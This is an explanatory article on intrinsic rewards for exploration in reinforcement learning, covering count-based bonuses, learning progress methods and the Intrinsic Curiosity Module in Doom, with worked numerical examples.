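# Learning progress, random network distillation and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module: rewards for exploration in reinforcement learning

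## Exploration when rewards are rare

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Standard methods work well when rewards are frequent but badly when they are rare, because a program that has never received a reward has nothing to learn from. One remedy, which goes back to at least 1991, is to have the program reward itself for exploring. Learning progress, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) and random network distillation (RND) are three ways of computing this reward. Each trains a model to predict something and calculates the reward from the model's errors. They differ in what the model predicts and in whether the reward depends on the error itself or on a decrease in the error.

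### Agents, rewards and returns

The learning program is called the agent, and whatever it interacts with is called the environment. At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as a video-game screen, and picks an action, such as pressing a button. The environment then changes and returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is called its policy, and is now usually a neural network. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a beginners' course, distinguishes the observation from the state, which is a complete description of the environment at that moment. For example, a player in a maze observes one corridor, while the state includes the whole maze. Many tasks are divided into episodes, which end when the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of time.

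Training pushes the policy towards a higher return, meaning the sum of the rewards from now on. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Kevin Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent does better by reaching it sooner. By the same calculation, a reward of 1 that is 350 steps away is worth only 0.03.

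To learn which actions lead to reward, the agent has to try some that do not currently look best. It usually does this by adding randomness to its choices. An ε-greedy agent takes the action it currently rates highest most of the time and a uniformly random one with a small probability ε. Agents that control motors often add random noise to each command. This is enough when almost any behaviour produces some reward. It fails when the extrinsic reward (the reward the environment gives for doing the task) is sparse, meaning so rare that random behaviour almost never finds it.

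*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example in which random exploration fails badly. A boat starts in the top left corner of a grid with N rows and N columns. At every step it drops one row and moves either left or right, and a chest that may hold treasure lies in the bottom right corner. The agent opens the chest only if it goes right at all N steps. If it picks each action by a coin toss, it succeeds with probability (1/2)^N in each episode, so it needs 2^N episodes on average. That is 1,024 episodes for N = 10, about a million for N = 20, and about 1.1 quadrillion for N = 50, which would take 36 years at a million episodes per second. An agent that went right wherever it had learned which action does so, and guessed elsewhere, would learn the whole route for N = 50 in at most 50 episodes, because in each one it would learn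 the correct action in at least one more cell on the route.

Learning from reward can even make the treasure harder to find. Each move to the right in this grid brings a tiny penalty, which the agent discovers at once, but it finds the treasure only at the end. An agent that follows the rewards it has seen therefore turns away from the treasure.

The grid is an extreme case because only one sequence of actions works. In most games many routes lead to the goal, so 2^N overstates the difficulty, but the reward can still be very hard to find by chance. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) tests ICM in a Doom maze where the agent has four actions and earns a single reward of 1 for reaching a vest. From the farthest room, this takes about 350 well-chosen steps. An agent that moves at random tends to undo its own steps and stay near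 where it began. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used a similar maze of nine rooms and found that an agent trained only on the extrinsic reward did not reach the goal in any trial.

Designers can sometimes add small rewards by hand for getting closer to the goal. But Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, point out that rewarding an agent for getting closer to the exit of a maze requires knowing the shortest path to the exit, which is what the agent was meant to find.

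### Paying for novelty

The alternative is an intrinsic reward, or exploration bonus, which the agent computes for itself from its own experience. The learning algorithm stays as it was and simply receives a different number at each step:

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

The coefficient β sets how much the intrinsic reward for exploring counts relative to the extrinsic reward for doing the task. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers usually fix β by hand and that its value can strongly affect learning. If the extrinsic reward is set to zero, the agent is trained only to explore. Unlike the extrinsic reward, the intrinsic reward changes during training. A room that gave a large intrinsic reward on the first visit should give little on the thousandth.

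The simplest intrinsic reward is a count-based bonus. If the agent has been in a state n times, the bonus is 1/√n, which is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The square root is used because the uncertainty of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the bonus roughly reflects how much the agent still has to learn about that state. If the bonus falls faster, as 1/n, the agent can explore too little for any guarantee of near-optimal behaviour. Because the return adds up future rewards, the agent can learn to cross ten familiar rooms to reach an eleventh that it has seen only twice. But it must first find the eleventh room by chance, and Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016) state in *#Exploration* that some undirected exploration remains necessary at the start.

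Counting visits to each state works when the environment has a few thousand distinct states, but not when the states are images. Pathak and colleagues gave their agents greyscale frames of only 42 by 42 pixels, yet with 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible frames has more than 4,200 digits. A shadow or a moving enemy makes a frame new to the agent, so nearly every frame arrives with a count of zero and earns the full bonus, which gives the agent no direction to explore.

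What the agent needs is a count that similar images share. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, derived one from a density model, a model that assigns each image a probability given the images so far. Let p be the probability of an image just before the model learns from it, and p′ the probability just after. Had the model merely kept a tally, with N sightings of this image among n, then p would equal N/n and p′ would equal (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving the two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

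N = p(1 − p′) / (p′ − p)

If an image was one of ten past observations, then p = 1/10 and p′ = 2/11, and the formula gives exactly 1. With a real density model, the pseudo-count need not be a whole number, and it can exceed zero for a new image that resembles old ones. Bellemare and colleagues tested the pseudo-count on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in line with the real number of crossings, although the cars were in different places each time. With a bonus based on pseudo-counts, their agent learned within 50 million frames to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes the rewards in that game as hundreds of steps apart even under optimal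 play.

Tang and colleagues used a cruder method. They sorted observations into bins with a hash function, which gives similar inputs the same short code, and counted visits to each bin. With this method, the agent reached the goal in four simulated control tasks with sparse rewards where the same learning algorithm with random motor noise failed completely. On Atari games, the results depended on what they hashed, because that determined which images counted as alike, and no single choice was best in every game. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored 0 with raw pixels, 75 with features from a network trained to compress the screen, and 238 with a hand-designed summary of the screen. In Frostbite, it scored higher with raw pixels than with the hand-designed summary.

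### Prediction in place of counting

Prediction error can replace a count. A forward model predicts the next observation from the current one and the action, whereas a density model ignores the order of observations. Prediction error is the distance between the predicted observation and the actual one. It tends to be large for steps unlike any in the training data and to fall as similar steps accumulate, much as 1/√n does. Unlike a count, it doesn't require anyone to decide when two images are the same.

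Predicting every pixel is a poor way to do this, however. Pathak and colleagues give the example of tree leaves moving in a breeze. No model will predict the position of every leaf correctly, so the error stays high even though the leaves are irrelevant to anything the agent does. The common solution is to convert each observation into a shorter vector of numbers, called its features, and to predict those instead of pixels. The features may come from a network trained to compress images, a network with fixed random weights, or an inverse model, which infers from two successive observations the action that led from one to the other. An inverse model's features have to capture what the action changed, but they can leave out the leaves. The risk is that they also leave out something important that the agent cannot immediately affect.

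*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data, and more data would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment or the sensors, and remains however much data is collected. For example, ten thousand tosses of a coin of unknown bias are enough to estimate the bias to within about a percentage point, which removes nearly all the epistemic uncertainty. But if the coin is fair, the next toss is still as hard to predict as the first. Only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to explore. Prediction error includes both kinds, along with any error from a model that is too small or badly trained.

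The noisy-TV problem is a thought experiment that illustrates the consequence of this. An agent whose reward is the error of its forward model explores a maze with a television showing static on one wall. The corridors are new at first and give high rewards, but the model soon learns to predict them and their reward falls towards zero. The static never becomes predictable. If it fills a view of 42 by 42 pixels, each black (0) or white (1) at random, the best possible prediction is 0.5 for every pixel, which gives a squared error of 0.25 per pixel and 441 for the frame at every step. The agent therefore maximises its return by standing in front of the screen. Burda and colleagues observe in the large-scale study that even a perfect model does not help, because the expected reward then equals the entropy of the transition, a measure of its randomness.

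Pathak and colleagues credit the white-noise television to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Later versions give the agent a remote control, so that its own actions trigger the noise. Features from an inverse model leave out what the agent cannot influence, but they may well keep noise that it triggers itself. Plain visit counts do no better, because every frame of static is a new state. The thought experiment is a clear test for any proposed bonus, but it cannot show how often real tasks contain such a screen, and therefore how serious the problem is in practice.

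The three methods handle unpredictable noise, such as static, differently. Learning progress rewards the agent for improvement in a predictive model, so static should produce no reward because the model learns nothing from it. ICM rewards the agent for the error of a forward model that predicts features learned by an inverse model. These features need not represent static that the agent's actions do not affect. RND rewards the agent for a trained network's error in predicting the output of a fixed random network on the current observation, which is a deterministic function of that observation.

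### Pixels, state variables and kinds of action

The form of the observation affects all of these methods. A simulated robot can be observed through a camera, as a grid of pixel values, or through a short list of state variables, such as joint angles and velocities. In *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019) remark that an agent learns to navigate more easily from coordinates than from first-person images. The distance between two sets of coordinates measures how far apart the positions are. With pixels, the agent has to extract positions from the image before it can act on them, and an intrinsic reward based on prediction needs a feature space in which errors reflect more than changes of light and texture. A single frame also doesn't show motion, so Pathak and colleagues gave their agents the current frame and the previous three.

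The other property is whether actions are discrete or continuous. Atari games have discrete actions, so the policy assigns a probability to each of a few moves and samples one. Robot control usually has continuous actions. Each action is a vector with one real number per motor, and the policy typically outputs an average command and a spread around it. Some learning algorithms handle only one of the two kinds directly. One workaround is to divide each action dimension into bins. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues did this for a juggling task with two action dimensions, using five bins for each, which gave 25 actions, and they trained the agent from pixels. They also discretized the actions of a simulated ant with eight joints. With five bins per joint and a separate action for every combination, the ant would have 390,625 actions. The form of the action also determines what the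 inverse model has to output. In Doom it chooses among four actions, while for an ant with continuous actions it would have to estimate eight real numbers.

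## Learning progress in early curious agents and robots

In a 1990 dissertation, Jürgen Schmidhuber described rewarding an agent for prediction error. In 1991 he described rewarding it for getting better at prediction. *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) used prediction error as the reward. One network predicted the next observation, an extra output predicted how wrong that prediction would be, and the agent learned to seek out situations where it expected a large error. As the model improved in those situations, the reward shrank, and the agent moved on to parts of the environment that it could not yet predict.

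In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), Schmidhuber gave two reasons for changing this reward. First, the agent keeps collecting reward from random parts of the environment, where the model cannot improve. This is now called the noisy-TV problem. Second, some parts of an environment are much harder to learn than others, and a reward for error favours the hard parts from the start. Schmidhuber wanted a system that solves the easy tasks first.

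The new system has a separate confidence network, which learns to output the average error of the forward model for each input. Both networks update after every step, and the agent receives

intrinsic reward = expected error before the update − expected error after the update

For a coin toss, the forward model's average error never changes, so the expected error settles at a constant and the reward averages zero. Where the model is improving, the expected error falls and the reward is positive. The agent chose its actions by Q-learning, which estimates the return of each action in each situation, so it could cross familiar areas to reach one where it expected to learn something.

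Schmidhuber tested this in a two-dimensional world with 100 states, some of which reacted at random. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the agent moved at random. Random movement is a weak baseline, though, and the paper reports no comparison with the earlier reward for prediction error, which would have been more informative.

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, later restated the idea in terms of data compression. A learner that can predict its data well can also store it in fewer bits. If a recording takes 1,000 bits to store today and 900 after the learner has found a pattern in it, the reward is the 100 bits saved. Static can't be compressed, and a familiar recording can't be compressed any further, so neither produces a reward. On this account, interest is the rate at which a particular learner gets better at compressing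 the data. Schmidhuber applies it to art, science and jokes as well as to artificial agents.

### Error and progress on the same three tasks

To see how the two rewards differ, suppose an agent can spend its time on a task it has mastered, a puzzle it is learning, or pure noise. It has measured its average prediction error on each one twice.

| Activity | Earlier error | Error now | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
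|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered task | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Puzzle | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Noise | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

At this point both rewards favour the puzzle. Suppose the agent practises until the puzzle's error has dropped from 0.60 to 0.40. The reward for error is now 0.40 for the puzzle and still 0.50 for the noise, so the agent leaves the puzzle partly solved and never returns. The reward for progress is 0.20 for the puzzle and 0 for the noise, so the agent stays until the puzzle's error stops falling. The reward for progress is then 0 for all three activities, and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

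The harm from rewarding prediction error depends on the size of the errors. Noise with an error of 0.005 would never have drawn the agent away from anything.

### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity

The example assumes that the agent knows which errors belong to which activity, but a robot that receives a continuous stream of sensor readings does not know this. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) pointed out that if such a robot simply compares its latest errors with the ones just before, it can be rewarded without learning anything. When it stops trying to grip objects, where its errors are high, and turns to something easy, its average error drops and it receives a reward for switching.

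They also objected to Schmidhuber's method of measuring error on the same situation just before and just after a single update. An estimate based on one experience is noisy, and the method fails with learners that memorise, because their error on an example drops to zero as soon as they have stored it, even if the example was noise.

Their algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, therefore compares errors over a longer period and only within one kind of situation, and it learns how to group situations into kinds. Each time the robot acts, it stores its sensor readings and motor settings as one vector, along with the sensor readings that followed. At first, all these examples belong to one region. When a region holds more than a set number of examples (250 in their calculations), the algorithm splits it in two along a single dimension, choosing the dimension and cutting point that make the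 outcomes within each part as similar as possible, measured by their variance. The same rule later splits the new regions.

Every region has its own predictor and its own list of squared errors. In the experiments the predictor was a nearest-neighbour method, which looks up the most similar stored example and predicts the same outcome. The list grows only when the robot acts in that region, so an interruption of an hour leaves no gap in it. The progress of a region is the difference between two averages from its list:

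progress = mean error 15 entries ago − mean error now

Each mean covers about 25 consecutive entries. When a region splits, both halves inherit the list, so each has an estimate from the start.

To choose an action, the robot samples candidate actions, finds the region each would fall into, and takes the one in whose region it has recently made the most learning progress. Sometimes it acts at random instead, with a probability that Oudeyer and colleagues give as 0.35 in one passage and 0.15 in another. They had the robot maximise only the reward of the next step, to keep the results easy to interpret. The robot therefore cannot plan a route to a distant place where it would learn more, which Schmidhuber's agent could in principle do.

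They first ran the algorithm on a simulated robot with two wheels and a sound generator, which had to predict its distance from a toy. Sounds in one frequency band made the toy move at random, sounds in another made it jump to the robot, and sounds in the remaining band stopped it, so the distance then depended on the wheel speeds. After about 250 random steps, the robot concentrated on the band that brought the toy to it, which is the easiest to predict. It then shifted to the band that stopped the toy, and it rarely chose the random one. Over 100 repetitions, it learned to predict the stopped toy about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random. An otherwise identical version that sought the largest error lost time on uninteresting situations.

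A robot acting at random was ahead for roughly the first 3,000 steps, because it spent a third of its time on the stopped toy while the curious robot was still exploring the easy band. The task also suited the algorithm. The sound frequency alone separated the three kinds of situation, and the first cut fell at 0.35, almost exactly on a border at 0.34.

### The playground experiment

The better-known test used a real robot. Oudeyer and colleagues put an AIBO, a robot dog made by Sony, on a baby's play mat with one toy that it could bite and another that it could bash with its leg. The robot could not walk. An action consisted of up to five numbers: the pan and tilt of the head, the strength and angle of a bash, and the depth of a crouching bite. Three binary sensors detected whether an object was in view, whether something was in the robot's mouth, and whether something was swinging in front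 of it. Its program did not specify that biting works on only one toy, or that the robot could detect a successful bash only while looking at the toy it had hit. After each action, the experimenters let everything come to rest so that no action affected the next. A run took most of a day.

In the run they describe in detail, the robot began by doing everything equally often, and it almost never managed to bite or bash a toy. Then it went through a series of phases:

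1. It only moved its head.
2. It bit in all directions, without looking at the bitable toy.
3. It bashed, also without aiming.
4. It looked around one of the toys, so that the toy moved in and out of view.
5. It bit the bitable toy, often successfully.
6. It bashed the other toy, often successfully.

The order follows the number of settings involved. Looking takes two, biting three and bashing four.

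To find out how consistently this happened, Oudeyer and colleagues recorded several thousand actions of the real robot, trained a model of the play mat on them, and ran the algorithm 200 times in that model. In 34% of the runs, a phase of looking came first and both biting and bashing went from unaimed to aimed. The robot reached a period of frequent successful bites in every run, and one of frequent successful bashes in 78%. In the large majority of runs, it concentrated on biting before bashing.

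So the robot commonly moves from simple to complex activities but rarely goes through the full sequence. The experiment has no control robot with a different reward. Oudeyer and colleagues argue that random action would give flat curves without phases, which is surely right, but a reward for prediction error or a count-based bonus might also have produced phases in some order. The robot also chose among movements that people had designed, and its sensors detected exactly the events that mattered.

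### How noisy a measured improvement is

Averaging over about 25 errors can still leave too much noise to measure small amounts of progress reliably. Suppose single errors in a region scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.3. The mean of 25 of them then has a standard deviation of 0.3/√25 = 0.06. The difference between two such means, taken from separate sets of 25 errors, has a standard deviation of 0.06 × √2, or about 0.085. If the true progress is 0.05, the measured value will be negative more than a quarter of the time.

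Noise in the measured improvements causes more trouble when the agent compares regions, because it picks the region with the highest value. If ten regions contain only noise, the largest of their measured improvements will average about 0.13. The agent will usually choose one of them over the region where it is making real progress of 0.05. To reduce the standard deviation of the measured improvement to 0.025, half the true progress, it would need 288 errors in each set. An error is much easier to estimate than an improvement. With 25 samples, a mean error of 0.50 is known to within about 0.06.

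In Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity the two sets overlap, because each mean covers about 25 entries and the two means are only 15 entries apart. The shared entries cancel in the difference, which lowers its standard deviation to about 0.066. But the predictor also has less time to improve between the two means. If the error falls steadily, progress of 0.05 over 25 entries is only 0.03 over 15, so the estimate is no more reliable.

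### Measured progress instead of visit counts

*Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Empirically Estimating Learning Progress* (Lopes, Lang and colleagues, 2012) added learning progress to R-MAX, an algorithm with formal guarantees. R-MAX counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state. Until the count reaches a threshold m, R-MAX treats the action as if it gave the highest possible reward, which encourages the agent to try it. After that, it uses the reward the agent has observed. The theory behind R-MAX requires very large thresholds. With 10 states, 5 actions and cautious settings, m exceeds one million. The threshold is also fixed in advance, regardless of how quickly the agent learns about a particular state.

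Lopes and colleagues replaced the count with a measure of how much the latest data improved the model:

progress = loss without the last 10 observations − loss with them + α × √variance

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what happened. The agent estimates it by predicting each observation from all the others. The loss alone can't show whether the agent has learned a state's transitions, because the lower limit of the loss is the entropy of those transitions, which is unknown to the agent.

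The last term is a safety margin against the problem described in the previous section, where measured progress is close to zero by chance. The variance in the paper's definition is that of single losses, which does not vanish with more data in a noisy state. The threshold must therefore be higher than the margin, or the agent would never count a noisy state as known. Lopes and colleagues argue that, in ordinary environments with a fixed, finite set of states, a suitable threshold gives their version the same kind of efficiency guarantee as R-MAX.

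They tested it in a grid of 25 states with one goal, some states with small penalties, and some with very unpredictable transitions. The best route was a detour around the unpredictable states. They also adapted a second algorithm, which uses a count-based bonus. They ran every method 20 times.

When the original algorithms had correct thresholds and prior assumptions for each state, all four algorithms found the best route, though the versions based on progress needed moderately more steps. When the thresholds and assumptions were wrong, the original algorithms did not converge to the best route. They kept exploring states they had already learned well and neglected states that needed more data. The versions based on progress still found the best route.

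In the last experiment, the transitions of one state on the best route changed after 900 steps. The original algorithms had started with correct assumptions, but they had already counted enough visits to that state and did not adjust. The new versions detected the change and explored again.

These results are good evidence for examining the data an agent has collected as well as counting it. They are weaker evidence about estimating progress in harder settings, because the environment has only 25 states and five actions, which gives 125 pairs to track. The agent can also tell exactly which state it is in, and it returns to the start every 30 steps. A more cautious uniform threshold would also have let R-MAX succeed when its assumptions were wrong, though it would have learned more slowly.

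### Progress over goals and tasks

Another way to get better estimates is to measure progress on whole tasks. A single attempt is a noisy measurement. If the agent succeeds half the time, the outcome, scored 0 or 1, has a standard deviation of 0.5. But averaging all attempts at a task reduces the noise, and the changes can be large. If an agent's success rate rises from 0.2 to 0.8 between two sets of 25 attempts, the difference is more than five times its standard error. Unpredictable observations also matter less, because static on a screen does not affect the score unless the task involves the static.

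Someone has to supply the tasks and a test of success. Learning progress determines which task the agent practises next, while the reward for success at that task trains the policy.

*Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (Graves, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) applied learning progress to networks that learn from examples, without a reinforcement learning agent. Before each training step, a bandit algorithm chose a task. Bandit algorithms repeatedly pick one of several options and learn from the payoffs which to pick more often. Here the payoff was a measure of progress divided by the time taken to process the example.

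The simplest of their measures, prediction gain, is the fall in the loss on a batch of examples after the network has trained on that same batch. They showed that for small training steps its average has two parts:

prediction gain = true progress + learning rate × variance of the gradient

The gradient is the direction in which an example pushes the network's weights. It varies a lot across noisy examples, because they conflict with one another. So if two tasks have equal true progress, prediction gain is higher for the noisier one. Measuring the loss on a fresh batch from the same task removes this bias, but makes the estimate noisier because it uses two random batches.

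In practice the biased measure, prediction gain, did better than the unbiased version. On 20 artificial question-answering tasks, choosing tasks by prediction gain led to faster learning and more tasks learned than choosing them uniformly at random, and the unbiased version showed a smaller benefit. In a copying problem with 169 levels of difficulty, both were somewhat faster than uniform choice. When tasks were chosen by growth in the network's complexity, the network solved the hardest level about twice as fast as it did with uniform choice and the same training method. Several other measures were no better than uniform choice or worse, and Graves and colleagues call uniform choice a surprisingly strong benchmark. They suspect that the tasks on which a network is improving fastest dominate its training even when tasks are chosen uniformly.

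In *CURIOUS*, Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018) let a reinforcement learning agent choose which kind of goal to practise. The agent controlled a simulated robot arm with two cubes in front of it, and there were four kinds of goal: reaching a point, pushing a cube, placing it at a point in space, and stacking one cube on the other. In a tenth of its episodes, the agent tested itself without the random noise it otherwise added to its movements. Its progress on a kind of goal was its success rate in the latest tests of that kind minus its rate in the tests before those. The agent chose each kind with a probability proportional to the absolute value of its progress on that kind, apart from a small share of random choices.

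Colas and colleagues added up to seven impossible kinds of goal, which involved cubes that moved randomly out of reach. With all seven, an agent that chooses goals at random spends only 4 of every 11 episodes on something it can learn. The advantage of choosing goals by learning progress grew as more impossible kinds were added. They also shifted the perceived position of one cube midway through training. Agents that followed learning progress regained 95% of their earlier success rate after 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for agents that chose at random.

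Four kinds of goal are few enough to test separately. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) used 25,000 goals, written in English, for a small language model acting in a text world where it could pick up objects, grow plants and raise animals. About 80% of the goals were impossible, for example because the scene had no water, and only 0.1% involved raising a carnivore. The agent trained for 500,000 episodes, an average of 20 attempts per goal. Testing every goal once would have taken another 25,000 episodes.

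A second copy of the language model estimates the probability that the agent will achieve a given goal, and it trains on the outcomes of recent episodes. The system also keeps older versions of this estimator and measures learning progress as the absolute difference between the current estimate and an old one. Because similar goals get similar estimates, one success can raise the estimate for hundreds of goals that the agent has not tried lately. On goals outside the training set, the estimates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately and had no information about new ones.

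Over eight seeds, this was the only method without expert help that reached a success rate of 90% in every category. A simpler method used categories supplied by the experimenters, with all impossible goals in one group. It estimated success about equally well and learned faster, so good groups evidently help a lot when someone can provide them.

### Regions, windows, forgetting and plateaus

Every measure of learning progress requires a choice of which experiences to compare. A large region of experiences can mix something learnable with noise, and a small one has too few prediction errors for a stable average. Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity splits regions along one dimension at a time, which is reasonable for five motor settings and three sensors. In a camera image, each dimension is the brightness of one pixel, so a split along one dimension separates almost nothing of interest. Later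 systems compute learning progress with deep networks instead, although Pathak and colleagues wrote when they introduced ICM that they knew of no feasible way to measure it.

Choosing the time window involves a similar compromise, because a short window makes the estimates of learning progress noisy and a long one makes them out of date. Colas and colleagues found that their moving averages lagged behind the true progress, so the agent kept practising what it had already mastered and was slow to detect that something new had become learnable.

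When an agent can forget, it matters whether the reward uses signed or absolute learning progress. Oudeyer and colleagues used a separate predictor for each region to protect old knowledge. A single network can lose one skill while it trains on another, and in a run of CURIOUS the success rate for placing the cube dropped after about 80,000 episodes. With signed progress, such a decline gives a negative reward and drives the agent away from the skill it needs to practise. CURIOUS and MAGELLAN both use the absolute value, so a decline draws the agent back to that skill.

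But the absolute value also has drawbacks. If a model's error repeatedly goes from 0.60 to 0.40 and back to 0.60, signed progress adds up to zero, while absolute progress adds up to 0.40 per cycle. Measurement noise also no longer cancels out. With the standard deviation of 0.085 from the earlier example, a region without progress appears to have an absolute progress of about 0.07 on average.

Plateaus are harder to fix, because a task the agent is about to start learning looks the same as an impossible one. If the puzzle's error stays at 0.80 for 10,000 steps before it begins to fall, its progress is zero throughout those steps, as it is for noise. All these systems depend on random choices to get past a plateau, which can be slow. In MAGELLAN, the share of random choices falls to 20%. If one goal in every thousand is a carnivore goal, random choice alone then selects one about once in 5,000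 episodes.

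## The Intrinsic Curiosity Module in Doom and Super Mario

Because Pathak and colleagues considered learning progress infeasible to compute, in 2017 they went back to prediction error as the reward and changed what the model has to predict. They rejected pixels because these are hard to predict and because much of what changes in a picture makes no difference to the agent. To decide what a model should predict instead, they divided everything that can change an observation into three groups:

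- things the agent controls
- things it can't control but that can affect it, such as a car with another driver
- things it can't control and that don't affect it, such as leaves in the wind

"Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" argues that a good feature space should represent whatever the agent controls and whatever can affect the agent, and leave out the rest. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module learns such features with an inverse model, so they don't have to be designed by hand for each game.

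### How the module computes its reward

ICM consists of an encoder, an inverse model and a forward model. The encoder converts an observation s into a feature vector φ(s). An observation is a stack of four greyscale frames of 42 by 42 pixels, or 7,056 numbers. Four convolutional layers, each with 32 filters, shrink the picture from 42 pixels a side to 21, 11, 6 and then 3, which leaves 3 × 3 × 32 = 288 features.

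The inverse model receives the features of two successive observations and outputs a probability for each possible action. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action a that the agent actually took:

inverse loss = −log p(aₜ | φ(sₜ), φ(sₜ₊₁))

With four actions, a model that assigns each a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39, and one that assigns the correct action 90% has a loss of 0.11.

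The forward model receives the features of the current observation and the action, and predicts the features of the next observation. If φ̂(sₜ₊₁) is its prediction, then

forward loss = ½ ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

intrinsic reward = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the formula adds up the squared errors of all 288 features. If there were only two features, with predicted values (0.2, 0.5) and actual values (0.6, 0.2), the squared errors would be 0.16 and 0.09, and the reward would be 0.125η. The agent's total reward is the sum of the intrinsic and extrinsic rewards, so the scaling factor η determines how much exploration counts relative to the task. Pathak and colleagues do not report its value.

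They combine all the training into one objective, to be minimised:

−λ × expected sum of rewards + (1 − β) × inverse loss + β × forward loss

They set λ = 0.1 and β = 0.2, so the inverse loss counts four times as much as the forward loss. This β only balances the two losses. The β in the first section weighted the intrinsic reward, which η does here.

The first term trains the policy, which has its own convolutional layers and shares no weights with ICM. The policy gradient treats the intrinsic reward as a given number, like a score from the game. The inverse loss trains the inverse model and, through it, the encoder. The forward loss trains the forward model.

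It is less clear whether the forward loss also trains the encoder. Read literally, the combined objective implies that it does, because the forward loss depends on the features. But *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) describes ICM's encoder as learning from the inverse loss alone. This matters because an encoder that learns from the forward loss can reduce it by discarding whatever is hard to predict. That helps against static, but it could also remove things the agent ought to explore.

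In the extreme case, the encoder would give every observation the same features. The forward loss would then be zero and the agent would never receive an intrinsic reward. The inverse loss prevents this collapse, because an action can't be inferred from two identical vectors. With four equally frequent actions, collapsed features would give a combined loss of 0.8 × 1.39 = 1.11. Features that let the inverse model assign 90% probability to the correct action would give a combined loss of 0.08 plus a fifth of the forward loss, which is lower as long as the forward loss stays below about 5. However, the inverse loss does not fix the scale of the features. If the encoder halves every feature, the inverse model can compensate with larger weights, but the intrinsic reward for the same relative error drops to a quarter.

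### Reaching the vest in Doom

Pathak and colleagues trained the policy with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), an algorithm in which several workers play separate copies of the game and update one shared network. They used twenty workers. The network had a memory of 256 units that carried information from one step to the next. In Doom the agent could move forward, move left, move right or do nothing, and during training it repeated each action for four frames.

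The maze with the vest has nine rooms, and each episode lasted at most 2,100 steps. The settings differed in where the agent started. In the "dense" setting, it started at one of 17 places spread across the map, some of them close to the vest. In the "sparse" setting, it always started about 270 steps from the vest by the best route, and in the "very sparse" setting, about 350.

Pathak et al. compared ICM with A3C alone with ε-greedy exploration, and with a version of ICM that had no inverse model and predicted the pixels of the next frame. They ran each method three times in each setting.

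| Setting | A3C alone | Pixel prediction | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | learned slowly | learned, but did worse than ICM | learned fastest |
| Sparse | failed | learned about as fast as ICM | learned quickly |
| Very sparse | never succeeded | never succeeded | perfect score in "66%" of runs |

The 66% success rate means that two of the three runs succeeded. With so few runs, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends from about 9% to 99%. The comparison with pixel prediction in the very sparse setting is just as uncertain. If the two methods were equally good and two of their six runs succeeded, both successful runs would be ICM's by chance one time in five.

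Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) replicated the result in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, which makes it more convincing. They reimplemented ICM with PPO, a newer policy-learning algorithm, and it reached a 100% success rate in all three settings. They too made three runs per setting, and they tuned the method on the same maze, so the replication confirms that ICM can solve the maze but gives little evidence of how well it works elsewhere.

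In the sparse setting, pixel prediction did about as well as prediction with the inverse model's features. Pathak and colleagues attribute this to the agent's fixed starting point, because seeing the same wall textures at the beginning of every episode makes the pixels easier to learn. In the dense setting, the agent starts in many places with different textures. Their explanation implies that the inverse features help most when the scenery varies a lot, which is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the textures separately.

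Pathak and colleagues also tested whether any fluctuating reward would have worked. They replaced the intrinsic reward with random numbers drawn from three kinds of distribution, each with a range of parameter values. None of these agents reached the vest in the sparse setting.

### A comparison with borrowed figures

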